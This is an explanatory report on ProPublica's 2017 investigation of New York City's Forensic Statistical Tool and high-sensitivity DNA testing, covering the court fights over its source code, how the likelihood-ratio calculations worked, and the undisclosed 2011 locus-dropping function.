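# ProPublica's 2017 investigation of New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool and low-copy DNA testing

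## What ProPublica reported and how it got the source code released

On 4 September 2017, the nonprofit news organization ProPublica and *The New York Times* published an investigation by ProPublica reporter Lauren Kirchner into two methods of DNA analysis. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (OCME), whose laboratory tests crime-scene evidence for the city's police, had developed both methods and used them in thousands of criminal cases. High-sensitivity testing, also called low copy number testing, involved copying very small amounts of DNA more times than laboratories usually do. The laboratory used the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a computer program, to assess whether a given person's DNA was in a sample containing DNA from several people. Kirchner reported that scientists questioned the validity of both methods. In October 2017, at ProPublica's request, a federal judge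 lifted the order that had kept FST's code secret, and ProPublica published the code online.

ProPublica's headline was *Thousands of Criminal Cases in New York Relied on Disputed DNA Testing Techniques*. The *Times* ran the story as *Traces of Crime*, and the blog Smith Forensic (2017) reposted it under that headline. Pacific Standard later reprinted it under a stronger headline, *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*. The word "negligent" came from defense lawyers who had complained about the laboratory, and no official body had found negligence in the two methods.

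Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a limited set of places where people tend to differ, rather than across the whole genome. Each place is called a locus, and the variants that occur there are called alleles. A person normally has one or two alleles at a locus, so three or more suggest a mixture, which is a sample with genetic material from two or more people. For a mixture, FST calculated a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed divided by its probability if the suspect did not.

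OCME needed state approval to adopt such methods. The New York State Commission on Forensic Science, which oversees the state's crime laboratories, is made up of laboratory officials, law enforcement representatives, lawyers and political appointees. Its DNA Subcommittee, a panel of scientists, reviews DNA methods for it. The subcommittee had approved high-sensitivity testing in 2005 and FST in 2010.

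### The September article

Kirchner reported OCME's estimate that the laboratory had used high-sensitivity testing in 3,450 cases over 11 years and FST in 1,350 cases over six. Cases that involved both methods may be counted in both totals, so the number of separate cases is between 3,450 and 4,800. Some came from outside New York. About 50 other jurisdictions, as far away as Bozeman, Montana, and Floresville, Texas, sent samples because of the laboratory's reputation and paid $1,100 for each. Brooklyn Eagle's *DNA lab techniques, 1 pioneered in New York, now under fire* (2017) traced that reputation partly to the laboratory's work identifying the remains of victims of the September 11 attacks.

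These figures count cases tested and can't be used to count doubtful convictions. Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, the OCME scientists who invented FST, testified in 2012 that about a third of its results favored the defendant, indicating that the defendant's DNA was probably absent. But the number of trials in which jurors heard FST evidence understates the program's influence. Few of the cases went to trial, and defense lawyers told Kirchner that most defendants with unfavorable FST results pleaded guilty. Eric Rosenbaum, who headed the DNA prosecutions unit in the Queens district attorney's office, called FST an "extremely powerful tool because it is devastating in court." Defendants who plead guilty give up most chances to contest the evidence, and Kirchner noted that their cases face significant barriers to reconsideration.

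Much of the article relied on people who had worked inside the system. Ranajit Chakraborty, who had developed the FBI's policy on DNA in the 1990s, had voted for both methods as a member of the DNA Subcommittee. When a defense lawyer asked him in court how he would vote on FST now, he answered, "My answer would be no." Eli Shapiro, a former technical leader in the laboratory, testified that the stress of signing off on FST reports was one reason he retired early. He later helped the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, with the laboratory's data. Caragine had been forced out in April 2013, after the state inspector general found that she had broken protocol by altering colleagues' FST results in two cases. She maintained that she had corrected her colleagues' errors. An OCME spokeswoman told Kirchner that technology consultants had written FST's code.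 A laboratory scientist who had worked on the techniques and asked to remain anonymous said that few people at the laboratory or on the subcommittee, if any, had the expertise to check it.

Chakraborty's reversal carries considerable weight because he knew the field and had nothing obvious to gain from admitting a mistake. Caragine's departure raises doubts about how the laboratory handled two cases, but it has little bearing on whether the method was sound.

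Three days before publication, the Legal Aid Society and the Federal Defenders of New York, part of a coalition of defense lawyers, wrote to the state inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, whose office is the designated watchdog for the state's crime laboratories. They accused OCME of "negligent conduct" and of hiding problems with its testing from the public and the courts, and asked Leahy Scott to investigate the thousands of past cases. A finding against the laboratory could have given convicted people grounds to reopen their cases if they could show that the flawed evidence had affected the outcome, although an inspector general has no power over the courts.

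OCME rejected the criticism. Timothy Kupferschmid, its chief of laboratories, told Kirchner that both methods were well tested and valid, and that the laboratory had switched methods to keep up with changing FBI standards. He compared the switch to buying a new pick-up truck when the old one "worked great." Barbara Sampson, the chief medical examiner, defended the testing in a post on Medium.

The laboratory had announced the change a year earlier, in a September 2016 memo telling clients that it would retire both methods on 1 January 2017. A new chemical kit would make the extra copying unnecessary, and STRmix, a commercial program that the FBI endorsed and dozens of public laboratories used, would replace FST. A federal judge had ordered OCME to give up FST's code only two months before the memo, but the timing is weak evidence that the order forced the change, because a laboratory ordinarily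 needs much longer than that to choose and test a new kit and a new program. Kupferschmid's explanation for the change may well be true, but neither it nor the change itself shows whether the old results were accurate.

### Scheck's motion and Stajic's vote

OCME's claim that the methods were well tested had already caused a dispute on the state commission. Barry Scheck, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, which uses DNA evidence to exonerate wrongly convicted prisoners, had sat on the commission since it was formed in 1994 and had voted for neither method. He was particularly concerned about how little DNA the laboratory was willing to test. During the approval process in 2005, its director at the time, Mechthild Prinz, had said that it would not copy samples smaller than 20 picograms, or about three cells' worth (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). Scheck later learned that the laboratory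 had copied smaller samples. The DNA sample in the case of Johnny Morgan, who was convicted of gun possession in the Bronx, weighed 14.15 picograms.

At the commission's meeting in October 2014, Scheck moved to compel OCME to hand over any validation studies of high-sensitivity testing on especially small samples. A validation study tests a method on samples whose contributors are known, and without one nobody can say how often the method errs at a given amount of DNA. Scheck accused laboratory officials of never having done the necessary studies, despite their assurances. "The day of reckoning is going to come," he told his fellow commissioners, pounding the table.

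The motion failed. Marina Stajic, who directed OCME's toxicology laboratory and sat on the commission, voted for it. She later testified that she thought the DNA laboratory should be open with its data. When Sampson heard about the vote the next morning, she emailed a colleague, "Hold me down." A lawyer for the DNA laboratory wrote of Stajic, "She sucks." In April 2015 Sampson and Kupferschmid fired Stajic, who had worked at OCME for 29 years. According to court documents, Kupferschmid then called a commission member to ask whether Stajic would lose her seat there too.

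Stajic sued Sampson, Kupferschmid and the city in February 2016 for violating her right to free speech. The defendants' lawyer argued that she could not prove why she had lost her job and that the Constitution did not protect her vote. The suit was still pending when Kirchner's article appeared. The city later settled it for $1 million, according to Lyon's *$1 Million Settlement for NYC Crime Lab Tech Who Blew Whistle*. The settlement did not determine why she lost her job, but the emails show that senior staff resented her for voting to disclose validation data. The vote left Scheck's question about the smallest samples unanswered.

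### *U.S. v. Johnson*

OCME also withheld FST's source code. Source code is the text of a program in a language that programmers can read, as distinct from object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs (Ram, 2018, *Innovating Criminal Justice*). An expert with access only to the installed program can run samples through it and look at the results, but needs the source code to find out which rules the program applies and whether they match its published description.

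The state's DNA Subcommittee voted unanimously in 2010 to recommend FST without access to its source code, ProPublica reported on 25 September 2017. Defense lawyers who asked for the code in state courts did not get it. In May 2012, a judge called one defense request for FST records overly broad, after OCME had estimated that its staff would need thousands of hours to collect them (New York Courts, 2012). The judge suggested that the defense inspect documents at OCME's offices and that OCME demonstrate the software there. At a long hearing in Brooklyn between 2012 and 2014, Legal Aid had the laboratory's validation studies, which a judge had ordered OCME to turn over, but its experts had to criticize FST's design without seeing the code.

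The case that changed this began in April 2015, when Kevin Johnson was staying at the Bronx apartment of his former girlfriend, Octaviea Martin, and the two argued about cleaning up spilled cooking oil. Martin's daughter called 911 and said Johnson was pointing a gun at her mother. Police found two socks wedged between the refrigerator and the wall, with a black pistol in one and a silver revolver in the other. Johnson already had a weapons conviction, and federal prosecutors charged him with illegal gun possession.

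OCME found a mixture of two people's DNA on one gun and three people's on the other. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for Johnson on the first gun and 66 million on the second. *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Coyle and Watters, 2016) describes a verbal scale on which a ratio between 100 and 1,000 is "strong support" for the view that the person contributed DNA, and anything above 1,000 is "very strong support."

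ProPublica's articles said the gun was 156 times more likely than not to contain Johnson's DNA, which is a common misreading of a likelihood ratio. The ratio means that the DNA result was 156 times more probable if Johnson had contributed than if he had not. The probability that he contributed also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence put the odds that he had handled the gun at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 156 would raise them to 156 to 1,000, a probability of about 13 percent. If the odds were even at the start, the same ratio would give a probability above 99 percent.

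Johnson's lawyers, Christopher Flood and Sylvie Levine of the Federal Defenders, asked for the source code. The government refused, saying FST was "proprietary and copyrighted" and belonged to the City of New York. Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal Southern District of New York ruled for the defense, becoming the first judge to order OCME to hand over the code. Kirchner dated the ruling to June 2016, but ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* dates it to July. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) also supports July, citing an order of 6 July and a protective order of 18 July from the court docket. An earlier oral ruling might explain the discrepancy.

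ABA Journal reported that Caproni found the code relevant and admissible at least for a Daubert hearing, the pretrial hearing at which a federal judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury. The parties had agreed to a protective order that classed the code as "Highly Confidential Material." Under that order, Flood, Levine and their expert could read the code but could not share it or discuss it with anyone outside the case, including lawyers whose clients faced evidence from the same program.

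The expert was Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a private forensics firm in Ohio. He concluded that "the correctness of the behavior of the FST software should be seriously questioned," mainly because the program dropped some data from its calculations. OCME called his criticisms stylistic. The public could not judge who was right because the available copies of his affidavits were heavily redacted.

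Caproni never ruled on whether FST was reliable, because prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the hearing on its admissibility was due to start. Johnson still pleaded guilty in May 2017, and on 28 August Caproni sentenced him to 28 months in prison, most of which he had already served. At the sentencing, Flood told her that Adams's critique "affects every result that has ever been produced by that software," and that the public therefore had an interest in letting Adams speak.

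### The motion and the release

ProPublica had meanwhile filed a public-records request for the code in July 2017. OCME denied it, citing the code's "sensitive nature" and arguing that disclosure would endanger the security of its computer systems. In August, the office's special counsel rejected ProPublica's appeal. In the Johnson case, the government had instead relied on ownership and copyright. The security objection is also less convincing because the laboratory had stopped using the program more than six months earlier.

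On 25 September ProPublica asked Caproni for permission to intervene in *U.S. v. Johnson* so that it could ask for the protective order to be lifted and the court records unsealed. It was represented by the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic at Yale Law School, which represents news organizations without charge. The motion cited the technology's importance to the integrity of criminal justice and "the overriding public interest in transparency," as ProPublica quoted it the following month. The defense sought the same result. Flood and Levine had announced that they would file their own motion, and Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* credits the unsealing to both the defense and ProPublica.

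Hannah Bloch-Wehba, one of the lawyers who represented ProPublica, later worked out the legal theory behind such requests in *Access to Algorithms*. She starts from the public's right to attend criminal proceedings, which the Supreme Court derived from the First Amendment in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980). Under *Press-Enterprise II* (1986), courts decide whether the right covers a proceeding by asking whether such proceedings have historically been open and whether openness helps them work well. Where the right applies, anyone who wants secrecy must show that it serves an overriding interest and is no broader than that interest requires. Bloch-Wehba argues that when the government uses a program to generate trial evidence, the right should also cover the program's methodology. Eidelman, in *The First Amendment Case for Public Access*, takes the same view of algorithms that produce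 evidence in criminal trials.

Several scholars had proposed protective orders as a fair compromise because they let a defendant test the evidence while keeping the owner's secrets from competitors. Bloch-Wehba objects that such orders create "information silos." Each defendant who wins access has to keep quiet about what they learn, so the next one has to start again, and a defendant who is about to plead guilty has little reason to fight for other defendants. The Johnson case closely fits that description, since Adams had raised doubts that could affect more than a thousand other cases, and the people in those cases could not read his reasons.

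The usual counterargument, that secrecy protects investment in new software, is weaker for OCME than for a private company, because a public laboratory had paid for FST, no other laboratory had adopted it, and OCME had switched to a competitor's product.

OCME did not oppose the motion. Its general counsel, Florence Hutner, wrote to Caproni on 6 October that the office "continues to stand behind the science that the FST source code operationalized." She also agreed to full disclosure of the expert affidavits, saying the redactions had worsened public misunderstanding of the code. Caproni lifted the protective order in the week of 16 October.

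Because OCME had dropped its opposition, Caproni's 2017 order settled no contested question of law. She did not have to choose between a claim of secrecy and a public right of access, and no higher court reviewed the matter. Courts generally give the public a weaker claim to material that the parties exchange before trial than to evidence they present in open court, and the prosecution had withdrawn the FST evidence before any hearing. An owner that kept fighting might have won on that point alone. In California, the owner of TrueAllele, a commercial program that does the same kind of work as FST, had already won against a defendant, whose claim to see the code is stronger than a newspaper's. The trial judge in *People v. Chubbs* ordered the owner to show its source code to the defense under a protective order, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. According to ABA Journal,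 the appeals judges held that validation studies and expert testimony were enough to judge the program's reliability. Caproni's 2016 ruling, which the government had contested, bears more directly on a defendant's access to source code than her 2017 order does, though a trial judge's ruling binds no other court.

ProPublica published the code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, along with Adams's unredacted affidavits. Flood told ProPublica that every person on whom OCME had issued an FST report could now learn "to what extent that was inaccurate," but the code alone shows only how the program calculates. To learn whether a particular result was wrong, someone has to obtain the laboratory data from that case and rerun the calculation.

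When ProPublica filed its motion, its president, Richard Tofel, said it envisioned publishing the code "alongside an analysis of its likely effectiveness." It appears never to have published such an analysis. In April 2018, Gordon (2018) compiled a reading list of ProPublica's coverage in *Genetics Salon*. The list, which may be incomplete, includes the code, the affidavits, a question-and-answer piece and an article on a New York City law about algorithms, but no study of how well FST performed. ProPublica made the code available, and other people did the technical work of identifying its flaws and working out how much they mattered.

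## How the two DNA methods worked

### High-sensitivity testing

A DNA laboratory extracts the DNA from a swab, measures how much there is, copies the loci it wants to compare, and runs the copies through a machine that shows each allele as a peak on a chart. Each copying cycle roughly doubles the DNA. OCME used 28 cycles for ordinary samples and 31 for samples of less than 100 picograms, and the three extra cycles produce up to eight times as much DNA.

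In *People v Burrus*, a Brooklyn trial judge described both of OCME's methods in detail and summarized a nine-month hearing on them (Chun 2023). The witnesses included Craig O'Connor, an assistant director of OCME's DNA laboratory, and John Buckleton, a New Zealand forensic scientist who testified for the prosecution. Buckleton had helped develop an earlier version of high-sensitivity testing in Britain, where the Forensic Science Service began using it in criminal cases in 2000, with 34 cycles.

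Extra cycles make faint peaks taller, but they can't restore DNA that the earlier cycles missed. A human cell holds about six picograms of DNA, with one copy of each of the two alleles at a locus, so a 20-picogram sample has only about three copies of each allele. With so few copies, chance has a large effect on the result. If one allele starts being copied three cycles late, it ends up with about an eighth as many copies as the other. If it is never copied, it is missing from the result, which forensic scientists call drop-out. Drop-in is the appearance of an allele that no contributor has, typically because a stray fragment of DNA got into the sample and 31 cycles copied it enough to produce a peak. Copying also creates small false peaks beside the real ones, known as stutter, which are more common in small samples.

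OCME's main safeguard was to copy three portions of each sample separately and accept an allele into a "consensus profile" only if it appeared in at least two of the three runs. *Validation of Testing and Interpretation Protocols for Low Template DNA Samples* (Caragine, Mikulasovich and colleagues, 2009) reports OCME's tests of this rule. Half of the 22 blank control samples produced stray alleles, but no stray allele appeared twice in the same control. With DNA from one known person, the consensus profile contained at least 92 percent of the expected alleles when each run had 25 picograms or more, 77 percent at 12.5 picograms and 51 percent at 6.25. The alleles that appeared in the profiles at the lowest amounts were correct.

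In mixtures, Caragine and colleagues could often determine the main contributor's profile but could not reliably determine the minor contributor's. O'Connor testified that when analysts compared a suspect with a mixture they could not separate into profiles, they also considered alleles that had appeared in only one run. The two-out-of-three rule therefore gave less protection in the kind of sample that FST was built to handle.

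Budowle, Eisenberg and van Daal (2009) thought high-sensitivity testing should be used only for investigative leads and identifying missing persons, not in criminal trials. Bruce Budowle, a former senior scientist at the FBI's laboratory, and his co-authors argued that the test was not robust because a laboratory could not expect the same result if it analyzed the same sample twice. O'Connor replied that the conclusion about whether to include a person should stay the same even if the alleles varied from run to run. Eli Shapiro, the former OCME technical leader, asked why the 31-cycle method did not show less drop-out than the 28-cycle method if it was an improvement. O'Connor agreed that it did not prevent drop-out, but said its value lay in interpretation rules that allowed for drop-out. The reliability of those rules depends on the testing behind them, which was most limited for the smallest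 samples.

### The smallest usable sample

On the state commission, Barry Scheck complained that OCME had promised a minimum of 20 picograms in 2005 and had then tested 14.15 picograms in Johnny Morgan's case. The minutes of the commission's December 2005 discussion of the method refer to a "stated minimum detection level of 20 picograms." O'Connor, who joined OCME in 2008, testified that his trainers had told him the laboratory never stated such a minimum. The minutes are the better evidence because they were written at the time.

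OCME's scientific argument was stronger. Its validation study covered amounts down to 6.25 picograms, about one cell's worth, and O'Connor put the laboratory's working limit at about five. In June 2014 the DNA Subcommittee unanimously told the commission that there was scientifically no lower limit on the quantity of DNA needed for the test. In September it added that OCME had made no substantive change to the procedure since 2005.

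OCME had tested samples smaller than Morgan's and had published the results five years before Scheck's motion. But its published figures for 12.5 and 6.25 picograms came from five cheek swabs and one commercial control sample, each with a single person's DNA. The mixtures it prepared for the same paper contained 25 to 100 picograms. Zoran Budimlija, who had worked on the validation and later gave evidence against the city in a civil case, said the validation had not shown the method to be reliable for mixtures below 25 picograms. O'Connor acknowledged that OCME had extrapolated its lower limit for mixtures from other data. The subcommittee's letter found that a laboratory may test any quantity of DNA, but that finding does not provide an error rate for a mixture of 14 picograms.

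### How FST calculated a likelihood ratio

Before FST, when OCME analysts could not separate a mixture into profiles, they reported only whether a person could have contributed to it. FST let them add a number to that finding. Analysts still compared the suspect with the mixture by eye first and, under the protocol that O'Connor described, ran the program only if they concluded that the suspect was a possible contributor. They then entered the alleles from each run, the suspect's profile, the amount of DNA and the estimated number of contributors, which for a mixture had to be two or three. The program already contained each allele's frequency in Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations.

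Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), give the general formula:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA result. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis, for example, that the mixture came from the suspect and one unknown person. Hd is the hypothesis assigned to the defense, for example, that it came from two unknown people unrelated to the suspect. A ratio above 1 favors Hp, and one below 1 favors Hd.

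FST did its calculation locus by locus. Programs of this type consider the alleles the unknown contributors might have had, and weight each possibility by how common those alleles are and by the probability of the drop-out and drop-in needed to produce the observed result. Hughes's *When Drop-ins are Really Inconvenient* gives an example from one of OCME's own test mixtures. At one locus, the person being compared had the alleles 12 and 14. Both appeared in the first two runs, but only 14 appeared in the third, so if he had contributed, his 12 must have dropped out of that run. FST's ratio for that locus was 1.71, which slightly favors including him.

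OCME obtained its drop-out rates by copying more than 2,000 samples from known people and counting the missing alleles. FST set the rate according to the amount of DNA, adjusting for the number of copying cycles, the number of contributors and their rough proportions. Most comparable programs instead estimate drop-out from peak heights, since a low peak suggests that the allele's partner may have dropped out. FST's co-inventor, Adele Mitchell, testified that OCME had compared approaches for a year and found that the amount of DNA predicted drop-out best on its own equipment, according to the Second Circuit's summary in *United States v. Jones* (2020).

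FST then multiplied the ratios for 15 loci, so modest ratios could produce a very large result. A ratio of 2.5 at every locus gives a total of about 930,000. An average of only 1.4 gives about 156, the figure for the first gun in Kevin Johnson's case. A single ratio well below 1 can also sharply reduce the total. If 14 loci have ratios of 2.5 and one has a ratio of 0.01, the total is about 3,700.

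Multiplying in this way assumes that the loci are independent. Ranajit Chakraborty, then on the DNA Subcommittee, asked in 2010 whether drop-out at one locus made drop-out at another more likely. OCME ran further tests and reported no consistent pattern.

The program did the calculation four times, once for each population, and OCME reported the lowest result because it did not know the race of whoever had left the DNA. Reports also described the ratio in words. A ratio between 1 and 10 gave "limited" support to the prosecution's hypothesis, one between 10 and 100 gave "moderate" support, and higher ratios gave "strong" or, starting at 1,000, "very strong" support. Johnson's two guns fell into the "strong" and "very strong" categories. The top category covered both the ratio of 1,340 in Dean Jones's robbery case and Johnson's 66 million.

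### Mayer Herskovic's case

In December 2013 a group of Hasidic men in Williamsburg, Brooklyn, beat Taj Patterson, a black student, and blinded him in one eye. Six days later police found one of his sneakers on a roof. OCME recovered 97.9 picograms of DNA from its heel, just under the cutoff for high-sensitivity testing, and concluded that the DNA came from two people. Mayer Herskovic, a young father from the neighborhood, had given police a DNA sample. No other physical evidence linked him to the attack. Judge Danny Chun, who later heard the *Burrus* case, convicted Herskovic without a jury and in March 2017 sentenced him to four years in prison.

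According to the Appellate Division, Second Department's decision in *People v Herskovic* (2018), FST produced two very different ratios from this sample. The ratio was 695,000 when the program compared the hypothesis that the DNA came from Herskovic and an unknown person with the hypothesis that it came from two unknown people. It was 133 when both hypotheses included Patterson, with either Herskovic or an unknown person as the other contributor. Patterson's DNA then explains part of the mixture under either hypothesis, so the ratio measures only how much better Herskovic explains the rest than an unknown person does. The second comparison is more sensible because the DNA came from Patterson's own shoe.

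ProPublica reported that the remaining DNA was "133 times more likely than not" to be Herskovic's, repeating the misreading in its account of the Johnson case. Here too, the probability depends on the prior odds, which are the odds before the DNA evidence. Suppose the DNA could equally well have come from Herskovic or any of 1,000 other men. The prior odds are then 1 to 1,000, the DNA evidence raises them to 133 to 1,000, and the probability that the DNA is his is about 12 percent. With the same prior odds, a ratio of 695,000 would give a probability of more than 99.8 percent, so the choice of hypotheses greatly affected the result.

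The appeals court made the same mistake when it wrote that it was 133 times "more likely" that the DNA came from Herskovic and Patterson. OCME's report in the *Burrus* case stated the condition correctly, saying that the mixture was 476 million times more probable *if* it had come from the defendant and the victim.

Herskovic's appeal lawyer, Donna Aldea, planned to argue that nobody had tested FST on a population as insular as the Hasidic Jews of Williamsburg, many of whom probably share ancestors and therefore DNA. FST's inventors had acknowledged that the program did not allow for relatives sharing alleles. If the real contributor was a distant cousin of Herskovic, the result was more probable under the defense hypothesis than FST calculated, and the true ratio was below 133. O'Connor later answered in the *Burrus* hearing that OCME's reports disclosed the limitation by specifying "unrelated"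 individuals, and that analysts could run a relative's profile if they had one. These replies help when the defense can name a particular relative, but are much less useful when the alternative suspects are an entire community. OCME also applied a standard correction for subgroups within a population, but this was no substitute for data about the Williamsburg community.

On 10 October 2018 the Appellate Division reversed the conviction and dismissed the indictment, finding that the verdict went against the weight of the evidence. Patterson had not identified any of his attackers, and witnesses gave conflicting accounts. Patterson testified that the "ringleader" pulled off his sneaker, and that Herskovic was not the ringleader. The judges found the DNA evidence "less than convincing." FST had used figures for Caucasians in general, without accounting for Herskovic's Hasidic ancestry, and the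 judges considered 133 "a relatively insubstantial number," though it counted as "strong support" on OCME's scale. The court did not rule on whether FST was reliable.

### The validation study and state approval

OCME tested FST on 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA. It made some from blood and cheek swabs, and took others from objects that several people had handled, such as a pen or a computer mouse. OCME compared each mixture with its real contributors and with 1,246 people who had not contributed. In the roughly 547,000 comparisons with non-contributors, FST gave a ratio above 1 in 163, or 0.03 percent, including five above 1,000.

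This is good evidence that FST seldom produced a very high ratio for an unrelated person under laboratory conditions. But the average includes harder cases. Clinton Hughes, a Legal Aid lawyer working with Shapiro, examined a 60-picogram mixture that OCME had swabbed from a pen after three laboratory employees touched it. Eight of the 1,246 non-contributors scored above 1, about 20 times the overall rate. One of them was the man with alleles 12 and 14, whose total ratio was 156.79, almost exactly the ratio prosecutors had for Johnson's first gun.

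Hughes traced the error largely to one locus. All three runs showed an allele there that none of the three employees carried, and the non-contributor happened to have inherited it from both parents. Shapiro calculated that without it the man's total would have been below 1. Under FST's preset rates, drop-in was rare, but the pen had 23 unexplained alleles, many in more than one run. OCME had cleaned the pen with bleach and alcohol beforehand, so either the cleaning failed or something else contaminated the sample. Hughes argued that a cautious analyst would have counted four contributors and declined to use FST. Budowle made a similar point in the Brooklyn hearing, testifying that "four contributors can look like two-person mixtures."

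O'Connor responded to such results by saying that any program will give some non-contributors a ratio above 1, and that in real casework an analyst would have excluded many of them by eye before running FST. OCME did not measure how many. Its casework figures give some reason to doubt that the screening was strict. In FST's first year, 36 percent of 511 results were below 1, even though analysts following the protocol would already have judged each of those people a possible contributor.

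OCME presented FST to the DNA Subcommittee at four meetings between November 2009 and October 2010. The members received the drop-out and drop-in rates, the statistical method, validation results, a user manual, some hand calculations that matched the program's output, and an executive summary of a validation file of more than 24 volumes. In May 2010 they asked for more work on the independence of loci, and in October they approved the program. The review was substantive, but it covered the method and a selection of results, not the source code. OCME later added the locus-dropping function without submitting it to the subcommittee.

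Chakraborty explained his vote by saying he had seen no flaw and that once the program was public, "if there is a flaw, it will come out." But OCME kept the code secret, so outside scientists could not do the checking he had counted on.

### Objections to the drop-out rates

Budowle, Shapiro and Chakraborty testified against FST at the Brooklyn hearing. According to Pacific Standard, Budowle's main objection was that FST treated every mixture of the same size as though it had lost or gained alleles in the same way. Mitchell answered that the amount of DNA had predicted drop-out well in OCME's tests, and that OCME had allowed for error by setting drop-out rates one standard deviation below those it observed. She said this reduced false positives but also lowered the ratios for true contributors. Shapiro thought that understating drop-out inflated the ratios.

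A low drop-out rate can lower or raise the ratio. It lowers the ratio for a suspect who matches only in part, because it makes the missing alleles harder to explain. When all the suspect's alleles are present, it can raise the ratio, because it becomes less plausible that someone else left the DNA and lost a few alleles. To check the direction of the effect in *Burrus*, Buckleton analyzed the sample with a similar program and his own estimates of the drop-out rates. He got 3.2 billion, where FST had given 476 million. OCME's rates therefore favored the defendant in that case, but one sample doesn't show whether they did in others.

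OCME's measurements of the amount of DNA in a sample could be off by about 30 percent, so 100 picograms might be measured as 70 or 130. An error of that size would change the drop-out rate and possibly the number of copying cycles. O'Connor told the federal court in the Jones case that no laboratory could expect to do better. Caragine and colleagues had found errors closer to 12 percent for very dilute samples. OCME had worked out its drop-out rates from samples measured in the same way, so the rates already reflected some of this error on average, but a bad measurement could still distort the result in an individual case.

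Chakraborty also objected that some of the non-contributor profiles were partly artificial. OCME's own reference database covered only 13 of the 15 loci, and Mitchell had simulated the other two from the kit manufacturer's allele frequencies. O'Connor called this common practice in validation studies and said STRmix's developers also recommend simulated profiles. Because each profile had 13 real loci, simulating the other two probably made little difference to the false-positive count.

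The use of clean samples is a more serious problem. Shapiro and Budowle complained that OCME had derived its drop-out rates from fresh, high-quality DNA, whereas heat, damp and time break crime-scene DNA into fragments, which makes long loci fail before short ones. OCME had damaged some samples with ultraviolet light and built a second version of FST using drop-out rates from them. It kept the original when the second version proved no better at separating contributors from non-contributors. O'Connor added that some of the ordinary test samples had also shown signs of degradation.

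That experiment shows that OCME did not ignore degradation, but it does not resolve the whole objection. Caragine and colleagues had themselves warned in 2009 that their measurement, which detected a short stretch of DNA, would predict less accurately how well a degraded sample would copy. FST used that same measurement to choose its drop-out rates. Even Buckleton, who defended the program as acceptable for casework, told Chun that he did not believe OCME had dealt with samples in which degradation left some loci with far less usable DNA than others.

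## What reviewers found in the code

### reQBT and Adams's review

Before anyone outside OCME could read FST's code, the Legal Aid Society had trouble reproducing some of the program's results. Clinton Hughes, a Legal Aid lawyer, and a group of college interns wrote reQBT, an open-source program meant to do the same calculations as FST, and ran it on the samples from OCME's validation study. Richard Torres, another Legal Aid lawyer, described the outcome in a guest post for CSAFE, a research center for forensic statistics. The two programs agreed in many cases but gave different ratios in others, and Hughes's team kept checking reQBT's code without finding out why.

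The team could not tell whether the two programs disagreed because the team had made a mistake, OCME had described its method incompletely, or FST contained an error. To find out, they needed FST itself, but OCME did not give defense experts the source code or a working copy of the program until the Johnson case.

In an email quoted in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022), Nathaniel Adams, the defense expert in that case, explained how he found the problem. He ran FST on a validation sample called Pen B and got a ratio that matched neither OCME's validation study nor an independent reproduction. The defense analysts then read the code and traced the difference to a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which had left three loci out of the calculation.

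Torres wrote that Adams's review confirmed Legal Aid's suspicions. The review confirmed that FST's calculations differed from OCME's description of them, but it may not explain why reQBT and FST disagreed. OCME added the function after its validation study, so the function could cause a mismatch only where Legal Aid compared reQBT with an FST result from after that change.

Adams set out his findings in two affidavits, which run to 51 and 13 pages according to Clarkson University's *Probabilistic Genotyping Software Packages*. Clarkson summarized part of his criticism as "sloppy software practice," which makes errors more likely but doesn't show that any particular result was wrong. In a comment above the locus-dropping function, for example, the programmer wrote that it removes alleles if their frequencies add up to more than 0.97, but the code removes the whole locus, and also does so at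 exactly 0.97. OCME could reasonably call the misleading comment a matter of style, but not the removal of loci, which changed the ratios.

### How the function worked

The function ran before FST calculated any ratios. For each locus, it listed every allele that appeared in any of the copying runs and added up the frequencies of those alleles in each of FST's four populations. If the sum reached 0.97 in at least one population, the function deleted the locus from the mixture, the suspect's profile and the profiles of any known contributors. FST then calculated all four ratios from the remaining loci, without notifying the analyst that it had dropped any.

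Suppose a mixture has six alleles at one locus, with frequencies of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.04 in the Asian population. These frequencies add up to 0.98, so FST removes the locus, even if the same alleles' frequencies add up to only 0.90 in the other three populations.

Removing a locus has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. If the other loci's ratios multiply to 40 and this locus has a ratio of 0.2, removing it raises the overall ratio from 8 to 40. On OCME's verbal scale, the evidence against the suspect rises from "limited" to "moderate" support. If the locus has a ratio of 5 instead, removing it lowers the overall ratio from 200 to 40, and the support falls from "strong" to "moderate."

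FST chose which loci to drop without using the suspect's alleles, so it dropped the same loci whoever it compared with the mixture, but the effect on each person depended on that person's alleles. For Pen B, the sample that exposed the function, Buckleton and colleagues cite Adams's figures for the three missing loci, which were 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. These multiply to about 2.2, so dropping all three cut the total by more than half, which favored the person being compared. Dropping the 0.53 locus alone would have nearly doubled the total.

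### The 2011 change and OCME's defense of it

OCME began using FST in casework in April 2011 and took it offline almost immediately for software maintenance. Using public-records requests and litigation, Matthews and colleagues found that OCME then changed the code, added the locus-dropping function and brought the program back in June 2011 without reporting the change to the state commission. In a June 2017 affidavit, Eugene Lien, an assistant director at OCME, said the commission and its DNA Subcommittee did not need to review the change because it "did not affect the methodology of the program."

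At the Daubert hearing in *United States v. Jones*, FST's co-inventor, Adele Mitchell, gave a fuller explanation, which the Second Circuit later summarized. When the allele frequencies at a locus added up to 97 percent or more, two statistical adjustments in the code could produce a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible for a ratio of two probabilities. OCME discovered this after the validation study.

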